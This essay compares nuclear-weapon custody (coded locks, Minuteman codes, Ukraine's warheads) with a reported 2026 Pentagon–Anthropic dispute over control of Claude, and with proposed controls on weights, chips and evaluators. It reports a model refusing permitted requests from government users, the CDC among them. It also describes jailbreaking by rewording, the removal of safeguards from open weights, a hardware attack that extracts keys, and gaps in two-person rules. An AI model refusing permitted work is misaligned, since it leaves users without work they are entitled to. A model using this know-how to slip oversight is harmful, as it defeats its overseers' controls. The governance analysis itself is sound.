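No one has legal authority over frontier AI comparable to the president's over nuclear weapons. A developer owns its model and sets the terms of use, and its board can dismiss the people who run the company. The US government claims a right to restrict who may use the model, based partly on a reading of export law that contradicts the government's earlier opinions. That law mostly concerns withholding a model, and gives officials little say over what a developer should do with one that stays in service.

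Developers and cloud companies physically possess the models they serve, and anyone can possess a model whose weights are published. The government generally uses frontier models without holding them, though this is less clear for models on classified military networks.

The technical means are the most widely divided. Cloud companies own many of the chips, but a developer's staff know how to change the model and train the next one. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave with that knowledge without taking any files. The threat was dangerous to the board because Microsoft could supply the chips and whatever else they needed. If every company with enough chips had refused to hire them, they would have had much less bargaining power.

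A developer can stop its own service within hours, and a cloud company can stop the copies on its machines. The US government showed in June that it could make a domestic developer stop its service, even on a disputed legal theory. The government's power is probably greatest over companies like Anthropic, which keep their weights private and have offices, staff and customers in the United States. It is much weaker over a foreign developer, and almost nonexistent over copies that strangers have already downloaded.

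## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over control after delivery

The Commerce Department's June letter stopped a service that Anthropic ran itself. Since February, the company had also been fighting the Pentagon over copies of Claude that ran on military systems without Anthropic's day-to-day involvement. The Pentagon said Anthropic might still control those copies, and Anthropic said it could not. Two federal courts reached opposite results.

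### Two limits on military use

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies. That July it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin describes three kinds of restriction that Anthropic puts on its commercial models. Some restrictions are trained into the model, automatic safeguards can intervene during a conversation, and a usage policy sets out what customers agree not to do. Claude Gov had looser restrictions: its monitoring software could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the risk scores it recorded. The usage policy for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign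 intelligence.

The policy still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would pick a target and launch the strike itself. Lin found that these two limits were purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on the military's copies and could not see how the model was being used. The company was relying only on a rule about use, which Truman had refused to do in 1948.

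In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth (the Defense Department now calls itself the Department of War) ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

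Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the limits on different grounds. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He told the Pentagon that Anthropic had set the limits because it knew how its models fail, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

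The first argument resembles an engineer's warning that a product isn't ready, and a buyer would be foolish to ignore it. The second is partly a political judgement that the law permits too much, and the Pentagon had a better case for resisting it. Thayer (2026) works for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei could answer that he had offered to give up the business.

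On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 pm on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the government shut a supplier out. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to compel the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

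The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but allowed departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

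The negotiations had not quite ended. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here."

### Whether Anthropic could switch Claude off

Michael had also written the four-page memo that justified the determination. In it he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He thought the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data. He described Claude as a black box under the control of a hostile party, perhaps with back doors (hidden ways into the system). He also claimed that Anthropic had demanded an approval role in operations.

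That last claim came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. An officer who had to call Anthropic during an operation would need its approval, at least for those uses, though Anthropic may well have meant the arrangement as a concession.

Michael also worried about a question an Anthropic executive had asked another defence contractor about Claude's part in an overseas operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press accounts in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. The Northern District of California had no record of what the executive was concerned about and no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop anything. Amodei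 had told the Pentagon before the February announcements that he did not object to this use of Claude.

Anthropic's main evidence on the technical question came from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. In a sworn declaration he described what happens when the military takes delivery of a model:

1. Anthropic provides the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors, and has no further role in deploying it.
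2. The cloud provider and the Pentagon test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks, and they decide whether to approve it.
3. The approved copy is static. It does not learn from use or degrade, and Anthropic cannot alter it, shut it down or read what users type.
4. Anthropic cannot patch the model as it might patch ordinary software. It has to train a new one, which goes through the same tests and approval before it replaces the old one.

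The company made the same argument to the appeals court in Washington, as Axios' *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* reported in April.

Anthropic was almost certainly right about the copies already delivered. Ramasamy had an obvious interest in saying what he did, but the Pentagon and its contractors ran the systems and were well placed to show that he was wrong. The government offered no evidence against him and stopped defending the claim that Anthropic could access a running copy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that it abandoned the claim in the Washington case too.

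The government then raised a different concern, that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivering it. Lin was not persuaded, because the Pentagon tested each new model and decided when to install it, and it did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's existing technology had found any tampering.

The government's worry has some merit, because testers can only try the situations they think of. Anthropic trains Claude on general principles as well as specific prohibitions, and those principles might affect its answer in a situation that nobody tried. A model that does every job it is tested on could still refuse another. However, this is true of any developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI. So the argument better supports caution about using AI in weapons than excluding one company.

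### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had made his determination under two separate laws, and Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains why this led to two cases. A challenge to the determination under the older law could go to a federal trial court, and Anthropic chose the one in northern California. A challenge under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, had to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Neither court was reviewing the other's decision.

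| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, two judges to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| General term for what they might do | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does motive matter? | Yes, the law targets covert and hostile acts | No |
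| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most of its claims | The exclusion stands |

Lin held that a company does not become an adversary by insisting openly on contract terms. She found that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that it broke the law by giving Anthropic no chance to respond before it acted and by not explaining why milder measures would fail. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

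The judges in Washington had been more cautious from the start, and in April they refused to suspend the exclusion while they reviewed it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes them weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

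The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same negotiations. Lin noted that Michael kept working towards a deal while Hegseth threatened Anthropic and then announced its punishment, and concluded that Hegseth was punishing the company for publicly criticising the government. According to National Law Review, the majority in Washington took the continuing talks as evidence that the Pentagon didn't mind Anthropic's advocacy and acted only because of the contract.

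Some evidence supports each reading. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" before the dispute became public, so Anthropic would probably have lost its contract even if Amodei had kept quiet. But a contract dispute doesn't explain nearly as well why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from any dealings with the company, or why Michael's memo listed its conduct in the press among the factors that had increased the risk.

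### Training as manipulation

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning bears more directly on who controls an AI model. Under the 2018 act, a supply chain risk includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product's design or operation so as to "manipulate" how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He considered this a certainty as well as a risk. RedState quotes him as having no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted "with noble intentions", but he thought the act covered what a supplier does to a product, whatever its reasons.

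Katsas accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about refusals. The D.C. Circuit found that trained restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes him as writing that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A defence system that depended on Claude might therefore "fail to engage".

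Katsas's point is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its two limits by technical means, because Lin was describing copies that the military already had, while Katsas's point holds for any model that Anthropic has yet to train. Anthropic could not intervene in the Pentagon's systems to stop a forbidden use, but it could have trained the next Claude Gov to refuse it. The Pentagon might have discovered this only by asking the model for that use.

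Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had said at the hearing in May that "for the life of me" she could see no evidence of malice, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her written argument relied on the ordinary rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it. A sign that bans "cars, lorries and other vehicles" probably doesn't ban prams. In the act, "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so she took it to mean subversive or deceptive interference. She thought Congress did not have in mind an American company that openly builds restrictions into its own product.

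She also argued that if the majority was right, the government could threaten any contractor with the label for enforcing a lawful restriction that officials disliked. National Law Review illustrates the point with everyday software. A provider that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government its service, and one that can send out updates could "manipulate" the program.

The dispute over the wording is fairly close. The older law already used the words "adversary" and "subvert", and Congress chose broader terms in 2018, which favours the majority. The act also limits agencies by requiring the agency head to find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

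Those limits had little effect in this case, though. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" rather than take the time to check Claude's uses one system at a time. It also doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic much more than an ordinary cancellation would have, since the company's reported value had risen above $900 billion. If judges defer this much on necessity, separating dangerous suppliers from merely stubborn ones depends mostly on the definition. Henderson's reading of it separates them much better, because nearly every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests.

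Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but a divided panel and a broad new reading of a statute make a rehearing more likely than usual. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work.

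### What the Pentagon got, and what it could not order

The Pentagon had a copy of Claude Gov running in its systems, which gave it most of the practical control over how people used the model, except for anything the model would refuse to do. If officers had used it to watch Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the newspapers.

Trained restrictions are an unusual form of control because they travel with the weights. The AEC needed a custodian at each depot to withhold a capsule, whereas a developer's restrictions work even on a classified network that its staff can't enter. But this also means nobody is there to use judgement. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The federal court for the Northern District of California found no sign that anyone at Anthropic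 meant to obstruct the agency, and the company worked with its partners to fix the problem once it heard. Anthropic could not have added or removed a restriction on a static copy in a military network without training and delivering another model.

The restrictions are also less secure than withholding a nuclear capsule. Users can sometimes get around them by rewording a request, and researchers had already removed most such restrictions from Meta's published model. The Pentagon might have been able to remove Claude's in a similar way if it had the weights in a form it could modify. It would then have relied on its own engineers to make sure the altered model still worked properly, which would have been difficult on a first attempt in a weapons system.

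Access to later models also mattered, because a static copy does not improve while the developer keeps building better ones. In April, with both cases under way, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it that month, and Amodei discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. Despite the label, officials still wanted Anthropic's new model while the Pentagon was describing the company in court as too dangerous to be its supplier.

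The law let Hegseth remove Claude and keep it out of military contracts, but gave him no way to get a version of Claude without Anthropic's two limits. The Defense Production Act was the only tool he mentioned that might have done that, and he didn't use it. The Act's reach in such a case is untested. A court could fairly easily order a company to delete two clauses from a contract, but it would be much harder to make its engineers retrain a model for work they think it can't do safely. Officials would also have trouble telling whether the engineers had done their best.

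The majority in Washington ended by weighing two dangers, an AI that shuts down in the middle of an operation and one that identifies targets that do not exist. It left the president and the secretary of war to decide between them. This settles who chooses what the military will use, but does not oblige anyone to sell it.

The Pentagon turned to another supplier, OpenAI, which said within hours of the February announcements that it had agreed to provide the Pentagon with AI. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a competitor's contract. Hegseth had warned him on 24 February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. Those alternatives gave the Pentagon much of its bargaining power. If every company able to build a frontier model had insisted on the same two limits, excluding them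 all would have left the military without one.

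## Can possession be separated from use? Codes, locks and outside inspectors

Anthropic could do nothing about a copy of Claude once the Pentagon was running it. Around 1960 the United States had a similar problem with its allies, whose aircraft and missiles carried American nuclear warheads. It wanted the allies to hold weapons they could not fire without American permission.

### What Congress found at the allied bases

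The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy oversaw the AEC and the military's nuclear work for Congress. In late 1960 five of its members, led by Representative Chet Holifield, inspected more than fifteen nuclear installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. The law required American custody of the warheads until war broke out. In a letter to President Kennedy, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) called the system in use "fictional".

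Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist, reproduces an account of what the inspectors saw on his Columbia University web page. In Germany and Turkey, allied aircraft stood on the runway with working nuclear weapons aboard and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. At the German airfield, someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly took off, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who advised the committee, told him to shoot the bomb. The account includes a caveat that its exact details are hazy, but Holifield was nearly as critical. At a closed hearing in September 1962, recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Executive Session* (1962), he said that friendly nations had custody for all practical purposes and that the Americans had only "token custody".

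Missiles raised the same problem. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, Ramey recalled that in 1958 the Defense Department had assured Congress it would keep nuclear components apart from the aircraft or missile meant to carry them. Under the "two-key" system that followed, the American warhead sat on a foreign-owned missile, and an American officer and the host country's crew each held a key. Ramey, who worked for the JCAE, thought this amounted to joint possession at most. He also noted that "fictions" about custody had begun between the AEC and the Pentagon, and asked whether officials were now extending them to foreign countries.

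Holifield worried about spies and saboteurs, and about what he called a colonel's revolt, in which allied officers would seize the weapons. Agnew suggested putting an electronic device on each weapon, with Americans holding the master control.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy and his adviser McGeorge Bundy stopped sending more weapons to the allies until plans for coded locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. These locks, which became known as permissive action links (PALs), keep a weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters the right code. On 6 June 1962, in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160), Kennedy ordered PALs for every nuclear weapon in the NATO commands, including those that American forces would fire.

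His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo a week earlier that set out four things a lock might do, in increasing order of difficulty:

1. Stop a single psychotic individual.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized it.

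Wiesner thought the existing hardware would probably stop a lone psychotic and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully achieve the fourth aim, because thieves with enough time might get around the lock. Achieving it would require a weapon that destroyed itself if anyone tampered with it. Designers later took roughly this approach. By Bellovin's account, they gave up on an indestructible lock and tried to make the weapon permanently inoperable if someone entered too many wrong codes or tried to bypass the lock.

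The simplest version was a combination lock over the socket for the weapon's arming plug. More advanced versions were electromechanical switches inside the weapon. Both kept something essential off the base, as the AEC had done with its capsules, but now it was a numerical code. Headquarters could send a code to Turkey in seconds, whereas a capsule had to go by air. This eased the always/never dilemma considerably, since a commander could have the weapon ready and still be unable to use it without the code. But a code is easy to copy, and the lock doesn't protect the weapon from its guards if they already know the code.

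Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the code, including the American custodian beside the weapon. If Washington released the code to the custodians, he noted, control would go back to what it had been before the locks. He meant this to reassure people who worried about readiness, but it also shows how the safeguard could disappear with the locks still in place.

The military's main objection was about communications. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Holifield's committee that a hurried device could in effect disarm American forces if an explosion destroyed the headquarters that held the code. He had some grounds for this, because the committee had found one base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris. Holifield partly agreed with him. He had wanted locks on weapons that allies could reach, but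 thought Kennedy had gone too far in ordering them for weapons that only Americans held.

### Which forces got locks, and when

Wiesner estimated that the whole NATO programme would take until August 1964. Kennedy's government gave it the highest national priority in March 1963, as the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records, but it still took much longer. After two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought in 1974, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many of the short-range weapons in Europe had no PALs, and that some commanders in the two countries wanted those weapons. In 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks.

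| Weapons | What kept the holders from using them alone | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons in NATO commands | Combination locks, then coded switches | Ordered in 1962, complete about 1976 |
| Bombers in the United States | Coded switches that block the release of an armed weapon | By 1976 or 1977 |
| Minuteman missiles | An unlocking code that arrives with the launch order | 1977, though the Air Force disputes the earlier history |
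| Missile submarines | A key in a safe that the crew cannot open without a message from shore | October 1997 |

Bellovin thinks the services came to accept PALs because the locks gave them more freedom. In a crisis, they could scatter weapons across Europe to make them harder for the Soviet Union to destroy or capture, and still control their use. This suggests that operators will accept a lock more readily if it gets them something they want.

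Submarines were an exception for 35 years because they carried no foreign crews, were unlikely to be captured, and might not receive messages while submerged. Mel Lyman, a retired Navy captain, writes in an article for the Naval Submarine League that the Navy also considered a lock redundant because launching a missile took so many people. The captain and the executive officer each had to announce the release order over separate systems, and the weapons crew had to hear both announcements before it could act.

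After the Cold War a government commission recommended locking up one critical component on each submarine. The Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Press Release* (1994) then called for coded controls on all nuclear systems, submarines included, by 1997. The Navy chose to lock up the captain's launch key, which now sits in a safe. A team on shore sets the combination, working in two groups that each know only half of it. The crew can work out the combination only from a code in the launch message. Lyman insists that the commission did not believe a crew would go rogue, and that the benefit was a second proof that an order was genuine. The lock still makes a rogue launch harder, even if that was not its purpose.

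### Were the Minuteman codes all zeros?

A two-person crew in an underground bunker controlled each group of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force. A panel in the bunker had eight small wheels for setting a code, and the missiles would not respond to a launch command until the panel had sent the right code.

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that SAC had set the code to eight zeros because it worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorised one. The crews all knew the code, and their checklist required them to confirm that nobody had dialled in anything else. Robert McNamara, who as defence secretary believed he had personally seen to the locks, told Blair he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged".

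The Air Force told the House Armed Services Committee that a launch code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with passages from the Air Force's own documents. In the 1973 technical manual, the wheels were set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist of that time had no step for entering a different code, which suggests that the zeros were not just how crews left the panel when it was idle. The March 1978 checklist did have such a step. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the change came about because SAC wanted to let one crew member sleep on duty. To allow that, it had to end the bunker's "independent launch capability" by removing the unlocking code from the bunker.

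The history is the strongest evidence here, because SAC wrote it for its own use and the code must have been there for SAC to remove it. Until 1977 the crews very probably had everything they needed to launch except an order. The Air Force's denial is compatible with this, because it concerns only which digits anyone had used to enable a missile, not where the code was.

Blair's account of SAC's motive is less certain. NSAM 160 covered only weapons in NATO commands, and in August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for Minuteman, according to a summary of the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). So SAC was probably not defying a written order from Kennedy. A 2004 mailing-list post, *The secret code is 00000000*, points out that PALs were mainly a defence against the physical capture of weapons, and calls the zeros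 unsurprising given how much the Pentagon feared a lock that failed in wartime. According to a recollection from the Navy's side in the Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide*, the Air Force chose its missile locks without outside pressure. That fits the change of 1977 better than anything in the 1960s.

Even on the most charitable reading, McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the lock worked, while the organisation it was supposed to restrain decided where to keep the code. He could have found this out by sending someone to read the checklist. Apparently he never did, and he went on believing in the lock for about forty years.

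### Ukraine's inherited warheads

The Minuteman crews had the code but were loyal to the government that owned the missiles. In Ukraine after 1991, the people holding the weapons changed their loyalty, while the codes stayed in Russia.

When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,650 nuclear warheads were on Ukrainian territory, by Time's count. Lines of command ran from the units in Ukraine directly to Moscow, bypassing the authorities in Kyiv, according to the historian Mariana Budjeryn in the Arms Control Association's *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*. In April 1992 Ukraine absorbed those units into its army, according to the journal Russia in Global Affairs. By mid-1993 many of them had sworn Ukrainian military oaths, including some that physically held warheads, the Belfer Center reports. Moscow could no longer rely on the units' obedience to keep control of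 the warheads, so it had to rely on its codes and equipment.

Estimates of how long the codes would have held vary. Senior Russian officers thought Ukraine was doing all it could to break them and would need six months to a year, according to Time. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s nukeless fate* (2023) cites unnamed Western analysts who put complete operational control 12 to 18 months away. Both sources had reasons to give a low number. Russia wanted other countries to put pressure on Ukraine, and the Ukrainian outlet was arguing that Ukraine had given up something valuable. The estimates also measure different things, because breaking the codes is only part of running an arsenal. Ukraine would also have needed its own command system and a way to maintain the warheads, and some of that work could be done only in Russia, where they were made. Still, the Belfer Center also thinks Ukraine could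 have developed what it lacked in a relatively short time, and nobody seems to have thought the separation would last for decades.

It lasted long enough for Ukraine to give up the weapons. Ukraine had promised to do so in the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, but some members of its parliament then wanted to claim ownership and seize operational control, according to UNITED24 Media's *A Timeline of How Ukraine Gave Up Its Nuclear Arsenal for Peace*. Pifer, who took part in the negotiations, recalls in *Book Forum* (2025) that the American government treated the matter as extremely urgent from 1991 to 1994. In 1994 Ukraine settled for security assurances and compensation that included fuel for its power stations, and the last warheads left in 1996.

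Ukraine could not fire the warheads it held, but they still gave it considerable bargaining power, mostly because it might have learned to fire them. The codes gave the negotiators perhaps an extra year or two, which they used to get the weapons out of Ukraine.

### Two people to open the weights

The simplest counterpart in AI is a rule that nobody can access a model's weights alone. It keeps any one employee from possessing the weights, and the two or more colleagues who must approve a request jointly control access. Anthropic has described such a rule since May 2025.

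The two-person rule protects well against a thief or a bribed engineer, but only if the second person pays attention. The Air Force had such a rule for Minuteman, and Blair says crews slept on duty for years while their superiors ignored it. Similarly, an engineer at a software company might approve a colleague's request without reading it because there are thirty more that day. The programs that serve the model also have to read the weights constantly, with no human approving each read. Anyone who can change those programs, or who runs the approval system, may have a way around the second person. A company can limit this risk by requiring two people for those changes as well and by keeping a log that neither of them can edit.

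### Encrypted weights and divided keys

A developer can also encrypt the weights, so that a stolen file is useless, and divide the key among several holders. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). Suppose the key is the number 17 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Pick a line that crosses the vertical axis at 17, say y = 17 + 5x, and give each person one point on it:

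- the first gets (1, 22)
- the second gets (2, 27)
- the third gets (3, 32)

Any two points determine the line, and the line gives the key, 17. Infinitely many lines pass through a single point, so one point doesn't reveal the key. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key. A system that requires three holders uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

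This separates holding the file from being able to read it. In principle a board, a government or a foreign partner could hold a share of the key. If the directors of a company like OpenAI held one, its staff could not work without it. The developer normally controls the whole key, and no frontier developer is publicly known to have given a share to an outsider.

Separating possession from use is also technically difficult, because chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model at a useful speed. The best answer so far is confidential computing, in which the hardware decrypts data only inside a protected area and first proves which software it is running, so that a key holder can check before releasing the key. Nvidia has offered this on its main AI chips since the H100, and OpenAI argued for extending such protection in *Reimagining Secure Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). But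 in *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) attached a home-made device to a server's memory and extracted secret keys that such proofs depend on, using less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a data-centre operator has.

The arrangement could also break down for more ordinary reasons. Key holders have the most power when a model starts up, and a service that runs for months rarely needs them. The researchers who train the model work with readable weights before anyone encrypts the finished version. And if an outage takes five hours to fix because a key holder was asleep, someone will propose keeping a spare set of shares in the building to avoid such delays, an argument similar to SAC's.

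### Chips that need a licence

The third proposal works on the computers and leaves the weights alone. Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024), in *Secure, Governable Chips*, made the general case for building such controls into AI hardware. Petrie (2024) described one design, called offline licensing:

1. A regulator issues a licence for a particular chip and a set amount of computation, and signs it with a secret key.
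2. The chip checks the signature using a matching public key, which it can do without an internet connection.
3. The chip counts the work it does and stops, or slows to a crawl, when the licence runs out.

An expiring licence separates owning a chip from being able to use it, and the regulator or the manufacturer holds the key. With such licences, the Commerce Department could have stopped a model in June 2026 without relying on Anthropic to obey. But a chip cannot easily detect which model it is running, so letting a licence expire would also stop the customer's other work on that chip.

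Petrie thought Nvidia's H100 already had the security features that a basic version needs. No company is publicly known to sell AI chips that work this way. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a much weaker control, a way to verify the location of exported chips. Nvidia opposed anything stronger in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), arguing that a built-in off switch would help hackers. This is close to Lemnitzer's worry about being disarmed by one's own lock. Foreign buyers don't want Washington to be able to turn off their computers. Pakistan reportedly had the same fear about American help with nuclear locks.

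The biggest gap in Petrie's design is existing chips. A software update could extend the design to some of them, but only if their owners installed it, and Petrie accepted that people with physical possession of a chip might defeat it. Regulators could also weaken the scheme by issuing licences for so much computation that nobody needed another.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outside inspection is the only one of the four that the leading companies have together promised in public. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI developers and committed Anthropic to accepting them whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

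On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). He called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

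An inspector leaves both possession and use with the company, which still holds the weights, runs the model and decides what to release. But the inspector can find out what the company is doing, so the company is no longer the only one that knows. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this makes a board or a government more likely to learn the facts in time to overrule the operator.

The AEC's civilian custodians could at first withhold the capsules. The military officers who later replaced them had the same formal duties, but their commander decided their next posting, and the AEC had no staff at the base to notice if they put his wishes first. The officers may well have followed the AEC's restrictions, but the AEC had given up its best way of checking.

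An embedded evaluator could drift the same way without being dishonest. He works in the company's offices, on its computers, with colleagues he likes, and he may hope for a job there, since few other employers pay as well for what he knows. If the company also chooses him and pays his organisation, it can replace him with someone easier to work with. Like the AEC's few employees at Site Baker, a handful of evaluators among thousands of engineers would also have to take most of what they were told on trust.

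The Joint Committee is a more encouraging precedent. Its members had no keys and no authority over any weapon, yet their trip in 1960 led to an order for locks within two years. Unlike most auditors, they brought their own weapons scientists, one of whom thought of the remedy, and they answered to Congress, which controlled the money. Even so, Ramey complained that the Pentagon had not officially told the committee about the two-key arrangement until it asked, and generally reported decisions only after making them. When the State Department tried to send its own official to see the allied bases, he got no further than Paris because General Lauris Norstad, the commander there, objected to the visit.

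A company can obstruct an evaluator as easily as Norstad did, by saying that a project is too sensitive or a meeting too early. How well the pledges work will therefore depend on whether evaluators can see a model while it is still in training, whether they can go to a government or the public without the company's consent, and whether anyone but the company can dismiss them. The strongest version would require an outside evaluator's signature before a release, giving the evaluator roughly the position the civilian custodian held in 1955. As reported, the pledges and the accord promise examination but leave the decision to release with the companies, which could withdraw from either without breaking any law.

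## Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The AEC custodian of 1955 guarded a metal capsule that was in one place at a time, was not needed on an ordinary day, and belonged to the government he worked for. None of this is true of a frontier model's weights. Some of these differences strengthen the position of whoever runs the model day to day, and others weaken it. The most important difference may be that AI could do the work of the people whose obedience nuclear control relied on.

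### Copies that nobody can count

Model weights are harder to remove than warheads because copies can stay behind. When the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996, Ukraine no longer had them, and inspectors could count them. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude, but Anthropic cannot check that every copy is gone. A contractor might keep a backup, perhaps without realising it.

This helps operators, because a customer or cloud company that once had readable weights can keep running the model after losing the right to do so. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) points out that other countries can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, but very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has released it openly.

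Copying also makes possession less useful in bargaining. Ukraine could extract compensation because Russia and the United States wanted particular warheads removed from its territory. Someone who holds a copy of a model has not deprived the developer of it, and the copy becomes outdated. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's standing, whereas the value of an AI system depends on how well it performs. The article allows that a breakthrough to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might change this. If the argument is right about present systems, a copy from 2026 will give its holder little influence in 2029, and much of the power will lie with whoever supplies the next version.

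Some harmful uses are exceptions because they don't need the latest model. A copy that can break into a hospital's computers today will still be able to in 2029 if the hospital hasn't updated them.

### No single decision to reserve for a president

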